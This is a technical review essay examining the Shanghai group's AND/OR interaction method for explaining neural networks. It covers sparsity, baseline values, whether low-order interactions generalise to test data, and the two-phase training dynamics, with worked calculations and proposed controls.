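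The paper with the sparsity proof appeared at ICLR 2024, and the group has released its code, so other researchers could run the missing controls. The Berkeley group's early work on AND effects provides outside support for sparsity, but it also concerns trained models.

### The baseline value

A photograph with several grey squares on it is unlike most training images, so the output may partly reflect how the network reacts to the squares. In an example from Ren and colleagues, blacking out a bird's forehead, eyes and beak could create a black line, a new pattern that the network may respond to. Blurring the forehead instead leaves it partly visible, so some of the effect of the whole head survives, and the method wrongly assigns it to the eyes and beak.

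They propose to judge baseline values by the interactions that result, and not by how natural the masked input looks. A good baseline value removes every effect that involves the masked variable and adds no new ones, so it should give the simplest description. They illustrate this with a function of two inputs (here without its scale factor):

f = (x_p − 2)(x_q − 3), at x_p = 3 and x_q = 4

With baseline values of 2 and 3, masking either variable brings the output to zero, and the only effect is a pair effect of 1. With a baseline value of 1 for both variables, the same function has a constant of 2, single-variable effects of −4 and −3, and a pair effect of 6. In general, m wrong baseline values can turn one pattern into up to 2^m patterns, and the extra ones are of lower order. A count of low-order interactions therefore partly depends on the choice of baseline values.

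Ren and colleagues also compared several ways of masking handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They calculated a ratio that is small when masking removes most of the original effects and introduces few new ones.

| Replacement for masked variables | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean value | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurred version | 0.42 | 0.73 |
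| Values plausible given the visible part | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Baseline values learned by their method | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The mean was the best of the simple options for digits but the worst for photographs. Later papers from the group still use fixed choices such as zero or a mask token, although for images they usually mask an early layer of the network instead of the pixels. The low ratios for the learned values are partly expected, because the method searches for values that leave few effects, and the ratio measures much the same thing.

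If researchers choose baseline values because they make the description sparse, its sparsity is weaker evidence about the network. A variable may also have no single correct baseline value. In the function x1·x2 + (x1 − 1)·x3, the first product is zero when x1 is 0, and the second is zero when x1 is 1. If x2 and x3 have baseline values of 0, using either 0 or 1 as the baseline for x1 gives three effects instead of two.

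Researchers who compute Shapley values have the same difficulty. Some of them avoid fixed baseline values and average the output over replacements that are plausible given the visible variables. This keeps the inputs more realistic, but Ren and colleagues note that it trades off accuracy and computation. It can also attribute an effect to a variable that the network ignores.

### The choice of ten variables

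The group chooses input variables differently from paper to paper. Zhang and colleagues select meaningful phrases by hand and, for images, use the ten most active of 25 blocks. In the study of training, Ren and colleagues divide an early layer into 64 patches and draw ten at random from the central 36. For the language models in the sparsity proof, they use words that members of the group had marked as meaningful for an earlier paper. The group finds sparse interactions under all these rules, so the choice of variables probably does not cause the sparsity.

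Extracting interactions among only ten variables can make them look simpler than they are. The other variables stay visible, so a pattern that includes some of them looks like a smaller one. Suppose an image classifier needs five particular patches from the central 36. Only about one in 1,500 random draws of ten patches includes all five. In 71% of draws, one or two of the five are included, and the extraction would show an interaction of order 1 or 2. Some of the apparent dominance of low orders could therefore come from using so few variables.

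Using more variables reduces this problem, but the descriptions then fit less well. When the Berkeley group treated every word of a long text as a variable, its sparse formulas left between 29% and 45% of the variation unexplained. Those formulas used Fourier terms and were estimated from a sample of masks, so some of the unexplained variation may be due to how the group searched for them.

### Cases without a sparse description

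Ren and colleagues' list of non-sparse cases includes noisy and periodic outputs, large ORs, parity tasks, and an output that depends on whether the number of visible variables is odd or even. They suggest treating a large OR as a single concept and removing small amounts of noise before computing the effects. The AND-OR version of the method does both.

A periodic output prevents a sparse description only if it changes quickly enough as variables become visible. Suppose the output is the sine of an angle, and each visible variable adds 60 degrees to the angle. Then 683 of the 1,023 AND effects among ten variables are about +0.87 or −0.87, which is as large as the output gets. If each variable adds only 6 degrees, the effects of pairs and larger sets are at most about 1% of the single-variable effects, so the description is sparse.

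A vote is also difficult to describe sparsely, though it is not on the group's list. Describing the rule "at least five of these nine patches are present" takes 256 AND effects, the largest of which is 70 times the size of the output. Using OR terms alone also takes 256. A network that combines many weak clues might behave somewhat like this, although a gradual response would be easier to describe than a sharp cut-off.

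Ren and colleagues report the exponent p for the small network they trained on parity, but not the number of salient interactions. That number might not have been large. If the network computes parity perfectly and masking replaces a digit with 0, then masking a digit that is already 0 changes nothing, so only sets made up entirely of ones have AND effects. A random string of ten digits has about 57 such sets on average, out of 1,024 possible sets. The language models in the same paper averaged about 30 to 50 salient AND effects per sentence, so a low count would not distinguish parity from tasks that the group considers typical. Parity differs mainly in the size of its effects, which double with each digit added to the set.

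### Matching outputs and sharing a mechanism

Two programs can give the same masked outputs and still work differently. Suppose two programs score a review whose only negative words are "dull" and "boring". The first outputs 1 if it finds at least one strongly negative word. The second adds up how negative the words are and caps the total at 1. Their outputs are identical for every masked version of the review, so both programs have the same single OR effect. But if both words are replaced with ones that are half as negative, the first program outputs 0 and the second still outputs 1.

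Ren and colleagues concede this point to critics such as Rudin, but reply that the interactions also recur across inputs and networks and have consistent effects. Most of the evidence comes from Li and Zhang, who trained pairs of networks for the same task and compared their salient interactions. About 50% to 95% of one network's salient interactions were also salient in the other, and the share was highest for the strongest interactions. For randomly chosen sets, the share was usually below 5%.

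The random baseline is easy to beat because most random sets are of middle order. If two lists each contained 20 of the 55 sets with one or two variables, they would share 36% of their sets by chance. But the result does not depend on the joint extraction that Chen and colleagues later used, which rewards agreement between networks.

Li and Zhang also measured whether an interaction pushes inputs of the same class in the same direction. The average agreement was usually above 80%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. In a task of locating a person from wireless signals, agreement fell when they randomly relabelled some training examples or added noise to the inputs. A dictionary of common interactions then also covered fewer of the interactions in each input. They also recoloured images to make birds blue and backgrounds red. Networks trained on these images had less of their interaction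 strength in sets of more than two patches, as expected if colour alone was enough for the task.

These experiments are good evidence that the interactions depend on what a network has learned, but weaker evidence that the network computes with AND and OR patterns. Two networks that respond similarly to masking will have similar AND effects, but they will also have similar Fourier coefficients and Shapley interaction indices. Finding the same interactions in different networks therefore shows that the networks have learned similar functions, however those functions are described.

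The group's statements are consistent with this reading. Ren and colleagues write that a network with a non-zero AND effect must "equivalently encode" an AND relationship, even though no single neuron represents it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other representations are possible and say that their method projects the network's patterns onto the space of interactions. If "encodes" means only that the masked outputs behave as if the network contained these patterns, the evidence supports the claim fairly well. The stronger claim, that the patterns are the basic steps of the network's inference, needs evidence that doesn't come from masking.

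### An experiment that could decide the matter

Tic-tac-toe endgames, which the group already uses as a test case, would be a good source of such evidence because the rule is known. A player wins by filling one of eight lines of three squares. On a board with one completed line, a network that has learned the rule should have a strong AND effect for those three squares. Researchers could compare a trained network with an untrained one and one trained on shuffled labels. For each, they could fit AND-OR terms, Fourier terms and a plain model of single squares and pairs (46 coefficients for nine squares). Using the same masks and the same limit on the number of terms would make the comparison fair.

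This would test sparsity, but it would not show which terms correspond to steps inside the network, because complete AND and Fourier descriptions predict identical outputs. Finding that out would require changing the network itself. Researchers could suppress directions in its internal activity, one at a time, and recompute both descriptions after each change. If the network detects each line as a unit, some of these changes should remove the AND effect of one line and leave the others intact. The same change would alter several Fourier coefficients at once, because an AND of three squares is spread over eight of them. If no change affected one AND pattern at a time, the AND-OR list would still usefully summarise how the network responds to masking, but there would be little reason to call its entries the network's steps of inference.

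## Do interactions among few inputs carry over to test data better?

AND and OR interactions might help to predict which parts of a network's behaviour carry over to new examples, even if they only summarise how the network responds to masking. The Shanghai group holds that low-order interactions usually carry over and high-order ones usually do not. The group itself ran all the tests of this claim described below.

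### Two tests of whether an interaction generalises

Zhou and colleagues apply one network to two sets of examples. For every possible set of m input variables, they average the AND effect over the training examples of a class and, separately, over its test examples. They then compare the two lists of averages, a and b, by their Jaccard similarity:

similarity = Σ min(a_i, b_i) / Σ max(a_i, b_i)

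The formula needs non-negative numbers, so each average gets two entries, one for its positive part and one for its negative part. An average of −0.2 becomes 0 and 0.2.

Suppose there are only two sets, with average effects of 0.6 and −0.2 on the training data and 0.4 and 0.1 on the test data. The training and test lists share 0.4 of the first effect and none of the second, because its sign changes. Their similarity is 0.4 / (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1) ≈ 0.44, whereas identical lists would score 1. Zhou and colleagues calculate this similarity for each order and average it over the classes.

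He et al. object that looking for each interaction in many test examples takes too much computation, especially for text, so they train a second network on the test data instead. An interaction in the first network counts as generalisable if it is also salient in the second network on the same input, with an effect of the same sign. This assumes that the second network has learned the patterns that are really in the test data.

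The averaging test, like the earlier tests for recurring interactions, works only when each variable means the same thing in every example. The second-network test avoids that requirement because both networks process the same input. But its result also depends on other differences between the networks, including their random starting weights.

Neither test measures whether an interaction helps the network classify correctly. A combination of patches that lowers the log-odds of the correct class in both networks still counts as generalisable. Some such effects are useful corrections, like the negative term that stops two overlapping clues from being counted twice, but others may be mistakes that both networks make.

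*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, part of the group's work on language models, uses "generalisable" in yet another way. It calls an interaction generalisable if a language model with a different architecture also has it. This measures agreement between models and involves no test data.

Both tests use training and test data from the same distribution. A combination that works only because of how the data were collected, such as a type of background that always appears with one bird species, would therefore pass either test.

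### What the tests found

Zhou and colleagues ran the averaging test on two seven-layer networks for tabular data, one for census records and one for television news, and on three image classifiers trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. In all five networks, the training and test averages were generally more similar for low-order interactions than for high-order ones.

*Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) extends the test to OR interactions and to two more data sets, CIFAR-10 photographs and SST-2 film-review sentences. Similarity again fell as the order of the interactions increased.

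The sentence result is hard to interpret because the researchers draw ten words at random from each sentence, so the variables do not correspond across sentences. All sets of a given order should then have about the same average effect. If effects of that order are mostly positive, the training and test averages will both be clearly positive and agree. If positive and negative effects cancel, both averages will be close to zero and consist mostly of noise. Similarity could therefore fall with order just because high-order effects cancel more. The tabular results are better evidence, since a column means the same thing in every row. MNIST falls in between, because the digits are roughly centred but people write them differently.

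For the second-network test, Zhang and colleagues split the training images of Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 categories, into two equal halves and trained one VGG-16 network on each. They treated the second half as the test data. The networks shared more than 70% of the first-order effect but only 32.75% of the sixth-order effect. They shared 42.7% of the positive effect and 31.6% of the negative effect. These are shares of total strength, so stronger interactions count for more.

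The figure of over 70% is for single patches, so the relevant comparison for joint effects is between pairs or triples and larger sets.

*How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* applies a similar test to eight image classifiers and four language models. Generalisable interactions were mainly of low order, and the paper uses this result to set the boundary of "low" at order 3, so the same data can't also test that boundary. Above order 3, about half of the interactions were positive and half negative, so their effects largely cancelled. A high-order interaction that fails to carry over may therefore change the output very little, as long as the others still cancel without it.

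Cheng and colleagues propose, more specifically, that the total strength of generalisable interactions declines steadily with order, while that of non-generalisable ones is proportional to the number of possible sets of variables at each order and so peaks at the middle orders. With ten variables, there are 10 sets of order 1, 252 of order 5 and 10 of order 9. If the total strength of non-generalisable interactions follows these counts, their average strength per set is the same at every order, and the very highest orders contain few of them because few sets exist there.

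To test this, Cheng and colleagues added random noise to the weights of trained networks and, in another experiment, made small changes to the images designed to mislead the network. In both cases, the interactions changed most at middle orders, and the changes closely fitted the predicted curve. But the researchers call these changes non-generalisable because the noise or the altered images caused them, and did not check the changes against test data. They also say their theory describes only the overall distribution and cannot predict whether a particular interaction will generalise.

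### The explanation from input noise

Zhou and colleagues argue that the decline occurs because high-order interactions are sensitive to small variations in the input. Their theorem assumes that independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation d is added to every variable. To simplify the mathematics, it also assumes that each variable's baseline value is the same distance a from its actual value.

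The simplest term in an AND effect of order k is a product of k distances from the baseline. After division by a^k, this product equals 1 when there is no noise. With noise e_i on variable i, it becomes

(1 + e_1/a)(1 + e_2/a) … (1 + e_k/a)

Each factor averages 1. Its square averages 1 + d²/a², because the cross term 2e_i/a averages zero. The factors are independent, so the average square of the whole product, its second moment, is

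(1 + d²/a²)^k

The variance is this number minus 1, the square of the average. It grows with order, but how fast depends on the noise.

| Order | Variance when d/a = 0.1 | Variance when d/a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 1.44 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 4.96 |

When the noise is half as large as the distance to the baseline, the order-8 term has almost nine times the variance of the order-2 term. With weak noise it has about four times the variance, so the variance grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables. The exponential growth that Zhou and colleagues emphasise therefore matters only when the noise is fairly large.

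A term's variance depends on the powers of its variables as well as its order. With d/a = 0.5, a single squared variable has a variance of 1.125, twice that of the simple pair. A real AND effect is a weighted sum of many such terms. Zhou and colleagues argue that the terms are roughly positively correlated, so the sum behaves like the individual terms, but they do not prove this.

They also measured the effect directly by adding Gaussian noise to the inputs of trained networks. The variance of the AND effects rose roughly exponentially with order. Another experiment used adversarial perturbations, which are small input changes chosen to make a network fail. The proportion of salient interactions that changed sign also rose with order, both in image classifiers and in the networks for tabular data.

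These results show that high-order effects are less stable, but instability is different from overfitting. If an effect varies widely from image to image but in the same way in both data sets, its training and test averages will converge as the researchers add more images. A difference that remained with very large samples would show that the network treats its training images differently. The theorem does not predict such a difference, because it applies equally to training images and new ones.

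### Wrong labels

Zhou and colleagues also varied how much a network had to memorise by giving wrong labels to 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the training images. They trained AlexNet, ResNet-20 and VGG-11 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with these labels. Nothing in an image of a 3 predicts that its label will be 7, so a network can fit that label only by learning something specific to the image.

Networks trained with more wrong labels had stronger high-order interactions. Networks trained with fewer wrong labels reached their final low-order interactions sooner.

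This is more direct evidence of a link with overfitting than the input-noise theorem, because the researchers controlled the cause. They divide interaction strength by the average change in output between the fully masked and fully visible images. If wrong labels make a network less confident, that division could raise the values at every order, so the larger rise at high orders is the informative part of the result.

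The experiment shows that memorising wrong labels strengthens high-order interactions, but these interactions may have other causes in a network trained on correct labels. Some may come from rules that really involve many variables. Others may arise because the output changes irregularly when variables are masked, which the AND formula turns into large high-order effects. A network that has memorised individual images probably has a more irregular output, so stronger high-order interactions could be a sign of memorising even if the network contains no high-order rules.

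### Learning a high-order target

In a simpler experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained a small network to compute a single AND of m variables out of ten. They trained it on all 1,024 combinations of present and absent variables. The correct output was 1 when all m variables were present and 0 otherwise, so a perfect network would have exactly one interaction.

The network usually learned the target directly when m was small. When m was large, it first learned low-order interactions, then higher-order ones, and only later removed the low-order ones. Zhou and colleagues call this a detour and see it as a reason high-order interactions are less likely to generalise.

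The shortage of positive examples probably explains much of the difficulty, since an AND of eight variables equals 1 on only four of the 1,024 inputs. A network that always outputs 0 would have a mean squared error of 0.004 on the order-8 target, so learning the correct rule would reduce the error very little. A mixture of low-order terms can also reduce this error by raising the output when many of the eight variables are present.

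This experiment has no test set, because the network trains on every possible input. The experiment therefore shows that high-order targets are harder to learn, but it does not show that they generalise less well once learned. Generalisation becomes relevant when data are limited, because most random samples of 100 inputs would contain no positive example of the order-8 target.

In this case, the wrong interactions are the low-order ones. For most of training, the network encodes simple patterns that are not in the target, and it has to lose them to become correct. This fits the view that networks prefer simple functions.

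### How much of the decline comes from the measurement

The greater noise in estimates of high-order effects can lower the Jaccard similarity by itself. Suppose every set of variables has exactly the same true average effect on training and test data, and that these averages are normally distributed across sets with a variance of 1. Suppose also that each measured average has an independent error whose variance is 0.02 at order 1 and doubles with each added variable. The correlation between the training and test measurements at order k is then

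ρ = 1 / (1 + 0.01 · 2^k)

and the expected similarity is approximately

(2 − √(2(1 − ρ))) / (2 + √(2(1 − ρ)))

In this example, the similarity is 0.82 at order 1, 0.48 at order 5 and 0.25 at order 8. For pure noise it would be about 0.17. The similarity falls steeply even though every interaction carries over perfectly.

Researchers could measure how much of the real decline has this cause by splitting the training examples into two random halves, each with as many examples as in the original comparison, and calculating the similarity between them. If the halves are no more similar at order 8 than the training and test data are, the low score is not a sign of overfitting.

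### Overlap by chance

The second-network test has a different problem. Some interactions will be salient in both networks by coincidence. If each network has k salient interactions among D possible sets, and the two lists are unrelated, they will share k²/D on average, which is large when D is small.

Researchers who compare lists of selected variables face the same problem. *A Hybrid Ensemble Feature Selection Design for Candidate Biomarkers Discovery* (2021), which selects genes that might indicate a disease, uses a correction proposed by Kuncheva:

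corrected share = (shared − k²/D) / (k − k²/D)

It is 0 when the lists overlap as much as expected by chance and 1 when they are identical. *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) lists it and the Jaccard index as the two most widely accepted measures of this kind.

The table applies the correction to invented counts for AND interactions among ten variables.

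| Order | Possible sets | Salient in each network | Shared | Uncorrected share | Expected by chance | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 71% | 4.9 | 5% |
| 5 | 252 | 6 | 2 | 33% | 0.14 | 32% |

The uncorrected shares are close to the published ones for orders 1 and 6, but the correction reverses their ranking. Two lists of seven variables chosen from ten can hardly avoid overlapping, while two lists of six sets chosen from 252 will rarely share any.

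The calculation ignores the requirement that the signs agree. If positive and negative effects were equally common and their signs unrelated, chance agreement would be half as large, and the corrected shares would be 56% and 33%. Low-order interactions would still be ahead, though by less than before. Single patches probably push mostly towards the correct class, so the true shares are likely to fall between these two cases. Whether the published decline remains after correction depends on how many interactions of each order and sign were salient.

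The correction also makes the high-order result look better than the paper suggests. There are 210 possible sets of order 6, so the second network would need about 69 salient AND interactions of that order alone to share 32.75% of the sixth-order effect by chance, even without the sign requirement. The networks in the group's sparsity survey averaged at most 79 salient interactions across all orders and both types. A good part of the sixth-order overlap is therefore probably real, although joint extraction, which rewards agreement, may raise the figure.

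Coincidence would not produce all of the overlap, but it could also contribute to the difference between positive and negative effects. If 57% of the salient interactions at some order are positive, a chance match will be positive in the second network 57% of the time and negative 43% of the time. The ratio of these two numbers is about the same as the ratio of the published shares, 42.7% and 31.6%.

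### The same problem in language models

*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* compares pairs of language models on the same prompts, with ten words as variables. The models had 2 to 22 interactions in common and 58 to 78 that they did not share. The shared interactions involved fewer words.

Each model therefore has about 80 interactions in the comparison. If these were spread evenly over all 2,046 possible AND and OR effects, two unrelated lists would share about three. If each list instead contained 12 of the 20 first-order effects, 20 of the 90 pairs, 20 of the 240 triples and 28 of the 420 sets of four, unrelated lists would share about 15 interactions, or about 8 if signs were random. Orders 1 and 2 would make up 77% of the shared interactions but only 40% of each list. Shared interactions can therefore be simpler than unshared ones even when the models have only a tendency towards low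 orders in common.

The paper's data on interaction strength are better evidence than these counts that the agreement is real. Shared interactions were much stronger on average than the others, and in pairs of more advanced models they accounted for 61% to 77% of the prediction score. Interactions matched by chance would be no stronger on average than others of the same order. Comparing strengths separately for each order would show whether the observed matches are.

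### All-or-nothing matches

A match also requires exactly the same set of variables. If one network has an interaction among six patches and the other has one among only five of them, the interaction counts as not carrying over at all. Suppose each patch in a pattern has an 83% chance, independently of the others, of also belonging to the corresponding pattern in the second network. Then 83% of first-order patterns would match but only 33% of sixth-order ones, even though each patch has the same chance of carrying over at both orders.

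This is a real reason, unlike chance overlap, to expect complex patterns to carry over exactly less often. But most of the sixth-order patterns in this example would still partly carry over. A score that gave credit for partial matches would distinguish them from patterns entirely absent from the second network.

The threshold for salience has a similar effect. An interaction just above the threshold in one network may be just below it in the other, and then it counts as missing. If high-order interactions are weaker, this will happen to them more often.

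### Differences that do not come from the data

Two networks can also differ because of their random starting weights. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues call an input a confusing sample if a network handles it with unusually high-order interactions. They found that networks with similar accuracy had almost entirely different confusing samples, even when the networks shared an architecture and training data.

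They then compared how much early-layer weights and training data affect which inputs confuse a network. Some pairs of networks had the same training data but different weights in their early layers. Others had the same early layers but separate training sets, of 1,000 images or 2,000 sentences each. The pairs with different early layers disagreed more about which inputs were confusing. Sharing just the first layer was enough to make the confusing inputs similar.

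The researchers trained these networks adversarially, on inputs altered to mislead them, so ordinary networks may behave differently. But the finding matters for the second-network test, because its two networks normally differ in both training data and starting weights. If the starting weights determine where high-order interactions appear, a low overlap at order 6 may have little to do with which images each network saw. Such interactions might still be arbitrary, which is close to what the group means by "noise", but that would not mean that they fit the training data and fail on the test data.

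### What would settle the question

Two controls would separate these explanations. The first is an estimate of the agreement expected by chance at each order. Researchers could randomly rename the ten variables in the second network's masked outputs, then repeat the extraction and comparison. Renaming keeps the number, strength, sign and order of the second network's interactions, and removes only their connection with particular variables. If the researchers extract interactions from both networks together, this control also shows how much agreement joint extraction creates by itself. It requires no further runs of either network.

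The other is a pair of networks trained on the same half of the data from different starting weights. If this pair also shared about 33% of its sixth-order effect, the different starting weights would explain the low overlap between networks trained on different halves. If it shared 60%, much of that low overlap would come from the data, as the group's interpretation requires.

Nobody appears to have published either control for transfer at each order. Li and Zhang's comparison with randomly chosen sets did not separate the orders. Correcting for chance may matter a good deal. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compared several overlap scores on all 16,384 pairs of subsets of seven variables, and the only score without this correction differed strongly from all the others.

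## How interactions change during training and whether they mark overfitting

If high-order interactions tend to fail on new data, a network should start to acquire them at about the time it starts to overfit. The Shanghai group reports this pattern in many networks and has built a theory to explain it. The group also suggests that researchers could watch the order of a network's interactions for signs of overfitting.

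### The two phases

*Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* first described the pattern. It covers several image classifiers, two small BERT models that classify film-review sentences, and DGCNN, which classifies three-dimensional objects represented as points. At intervals during training, the researchers measured the total strength of the salient interactions of each order among ten input variables.

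Before training, most interaction strength was in the middle orders. In the first phase of training, the middle and high orders shrank and the low orders grew, until most networks had little besides the lowest orders. In the second phase, higher orders gradually appeared and the loss gap widened. Ren and colleagues found the same sequence in a similar set of networks, trained for 256 or 512 epochs (passes through the training data) and measured on 50 test inputs each. Zhang and colleagues trained a VGG-16 on Tiny-ImageNet for 256 epochs, and orders 1 and 2 already dominated after the first eight.

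The match in timing is partly a result of definition, because the original paper defines the second phase as starting at the epoch when the loss gap begins to grow. The evidence for the match is that most networks had almost only low-order interactions just before this epoch. A stricter test would date the growth of the gap and the rise of higher-order interactions separately, and compare the dates over many training runs. For the second date, it could use the first epoch at which orders above 3 hold a tenth of the total strength.

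Ren and colleagues also gave random labels to 1% of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10, and to 5% in a set of bird photographs, to make the overfitting more visible. But the second phase also appeared on Tiny-ImageNet, film reviews and point clouds, where they added no wrong labels.

The first phase may partly result from the threshold for salience, which Ren and colleagues set at 3% of the change in output when the whole input is unmasked. An untrained network probably responds weakly to its input, so this change is small. If it grows from 0.1 before training to 10 afterwards, the threshold rises from 0.003 to 0.3, and a random effect of 0.01 is no longer counted, even if training leaves it unchanged. Plotting the effects without a threshold or rescaling would show how much the network removes.

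Cheng and colleagues report that one network, BERT-Medium, started with mainly very low-order interactions rather than middle-order ones. They suggest that it had learned these low-order interactions during its earlier training on a large body of text.

### A third phase

He and colleagues divide training into three phases and check at each stage which interactions carry over to a second network trained on the test data. In the first phase, the network loses many interactions that do not carry over and learns a few simple ones that do. In the second, it learns more complex interactions that carry over less well, and the test loss keeps falling but begins to level off. In the third, very few of the new interactions carry over, the gap between training and test loss keeps widening, and the test loss may rise.

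In the middle phase, order is already rising but the network is still getting better on new data, so anyone who treats the first rise as a warning would stop training too early. The text of this short technical report names no networks or data sets, which makes it hard to judge how general the three phases are.

He and colleagues also call the learning of non-generalisable interactions the "direct cause" of the loss gap, but their curves show only that the two occur together. Cheng and colleagues say that the interactions learned during overfitting largely cancel each other. If the new interactions do so too, they barely change the log-odds or the loss on a complete input, which is another reason to doubt the causal claim. Only the part that does not cancel could then affect the gap.

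### Learning as regression

Ren and colleagues try to explain the second phase mathematically. They consider only AND effects, since the same analysis carries over to OR effects.

The derivation starts from exact matching. For a single input, let J_T(S) be the trigger of the interaction T, which is 1 if every variable in T is visible in the masked version S and 0 otherwise. The output is then

v(S) = Σ over T of w_T · J_T(S)

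where w_T is the AND effect of T. The triggers are the same for every network, so training can change only the weights w_T. Ren and colleagues therefore treat learning as a linear regression that fits the weights to the finished network's outputs, y(S), on all 2^n masked versions. On its own, this regression simply returns the finished network's weights, w*, and predicts nothing about earlier epochs.

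To describe those epochs, they add noise to the triggers. The idea is that a half-trained network still contains much of its initial randomness and so detects each pattern unreliably. The trigger becomes J_T(S) + ε_T, where ε_T has mean zero and variance 2^|T|·σ², so each additional variable doubles the variance. If the noise terms are independent, the expected squared error is

L(w) = average over S of (y(S) − Σ_T w_T J_T(S))² + σ² · Σ_T 2^|T| w_T²

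The first part rewards a match with the finished network. The second penalises large weights, and the penalty doubles with each variable in the set. Setting the derivative to zero gives the closed-form solution

ŵ = (JᵀJ + 2ⁿC)⁻¹ JᵀJ w*

Here J is the table of triggers, with one row per masked version and one column per interaction, and C is a diagonal matrix with entries 2^|T|·σ². The theory models training as a gradual decrease in σ². When σ² reaches zero, ŵ equals w*.

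A single interaction of order k, fitted alone, shows why noise favours low orders. Its trigger is on in only one of every 2^k masked versions, so leaving the interaction out adds little error, while including it incurs a penalty proportional to 2^k. The best weight is

w* / (1 + 4^k σ²)

With σ² = 0.01, an interaction of order 1 has 96% of its final strength, one of order 3 has 61% and one of order 5 has 9%. With σ² = 0.0001, the order-5 interaction reaches 91%. Low orders would still be favoured without the doubling of the noise, because high-order triggers are rarely on. If every trigger had the same variance, the denominator would be 1 + 2^k σ².

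In the full solution, low-order terms also stand in for the high-order ones that the noise suppresses. Suppose a finished network with two input variables has a single interaction, an AND of both with an effect of 1. The formula then gives these values (plus a small constant term):

| σ² | Effect of each single variable | Effect of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
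| 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

The single-variable effects grow and then disappear during training. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar detour when a small network learned a high-order AND, so the theory is at least partly right about how networks learn such targets.

Ren and colleagues state that, in the general case, the solution always retains low-order interactions more easily than high-order ones, and that this advantage shrinks as σ² falls. They support this with calculations for several values of n but give no general proof. They also explain little about the first phase, describing it as the random initial interactions settling towards the solution for large σ² without deriving how that happens.

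### What the match with real networks proves

The theoretical distributions across orders match the measured ones well, but the theory relies heavily on measurements of the same network. Ren and colleagues take w* from the salient interactions of the fully trained network. For each earlier epoch, they choose the σ² that gives the best match. They acknowledge that they don't know how σ² relates to training progress.

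The theory therefore cannot predict whether a network will end up with high-order interactions, or when they will appear. Given the final interactions, it predicts how the distribution reaches that state from one dominated by low orders. The measured distributions matched this prediction, though they could have departed from it, for instance by gaining all orders at the same rate. But other formulas that suppress high orders and gradually weaken the suppression might match just as well. A simple one would multiply the final strength at order k by e^(−λk) and fit λ at each epoch. Without a comparison against such alternatives, the match is much stronger evidence that the suppression weakens gradually than that noisy triggers are the reason.

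The independence assumption is also doubtful. If the noise came from errors in the masked outputs, the errors in different interactions would be correlated. For example, the effects of {1} and {1,2} both use v({1}) and v(∅), with opposite signs, so their errors would have a correlation of −0.71.

The step from output noise to trigger noise is a larger difficulty. Ren and colleagues first show that independent output errors give an AND effect a variance of 2^|T|·σ². They convert this to noise in the trigger by dividing the error by the effect, w_T, so the trigger's variance is 2^|T|·σ²/w_T². If w_T is the weight being fitted, it cancels when this variance goes into the loss. The noise then adds only a constant, which favours no order. The penalty on high orders appears because Ren and colleagues next assume, for simplicity, that the trigger's variance does not depend on w_T.

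That assumption has some independent support. Noise in the input variables changes an AND effect roughly in proportion to its size, and the group has measured a variance that grows with order under such noise. The penalty may therefore be realistic, but the evidence for it is those measurements, not the calculation for output errors.

### Two distributions across orders

Cheng and colleagues use the two phases to support their claim that interactions which generalise are weaker at higher orders, while those which do not generalise are strongest at the middle orders. In image classifiers and BERT-Medium, interaction strength fell as order rose at the end of the first phase, when the loss gap was still near zero. They then continued training until the networks overfitted, and subtracted the earlier strength at each order from the later one. The difference peaked at the middle orders. Adding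 noise to the weights, or making small misleading changes to the images, had produced the same shape.

The subtraction uses absolute values, so a loss of strength at some order looks the same as a gain. More importantly, the experiment, like the noise tests, does not check the new interactions against test data. They are classed as non-generalisable because they appear while the loss gap is growing, but a network may learn useful and useless patterns at the same time.

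Cheng and colleagues also propose a way to split a network's interactions into the two kinds. They model the total strength at each order as the sum of two curves. The thinning curve comes from Ren and colleagues' regression formula, with an adjustable noise level and scale. The other is

β · (αn choose m)

where m is the order, β sets the height and α adjusts the effective number of variables. Since the peak is at about αn/2, the fit can move it. Altogether, four adjustable numbers describe twenty measured ones, the positive and negative strength at each of ten orders.

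This fit had small errors. When the researchers injected more noise, the middle-peaked part grew and the thinning part hardly changed. This is good evidence that the method can detect added noise, but not that the thinning part contains the interactions that generalise.

### What pure noise looks like

A middle peak is also what meaningless outputs would produce. Suppose that a network's output on every masked version of an input is an independent random number with standard deviation s. An AND effect of order k then has a standard deviation of 2^(k/2)·s, and there are "n choose k" such effects. Their expected total strength is about 0.8s times the number of sets times 2^(k/2). For ten input variables, this gives:

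| Order | Number of sets | Number of sets × 2^(k/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 14 |
| 2 | 45 | 90 |
| 3 | 120 | 339 |
| 4 | 210 | 840 |
| 5 | 252 | 1,426 |
| 6 | 210 | 1,680 |
| 7 | 120 | 1,358 |
| 8 | 45 | 720 |
| 9 | 10 | 226 |
| 10 | 1 | 32 |

The total peaks at order 6. Orders 4 to 7 hold 79% of it, and orders 1 and 2 hold less than 2%. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* explains the peak in untrained networks with a slightly different calculation, which assumes that all interaction effects have the same variance. Their total therefore follows the number of sets of each order and peaks at order 5. Real networks could fall on either side of these values. High-order effects shrink if similar masked inputs have similar errors, whereas a salience threshold mostly removes low-order noise, whose effects are smaller.

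The calculation supports the group's claim in one respect. If the interactions that appear during overfitting have the same distribution as noise, it is reasonable to think many of them are noise that will not help on new data. They also cancel each other, as random effects would.

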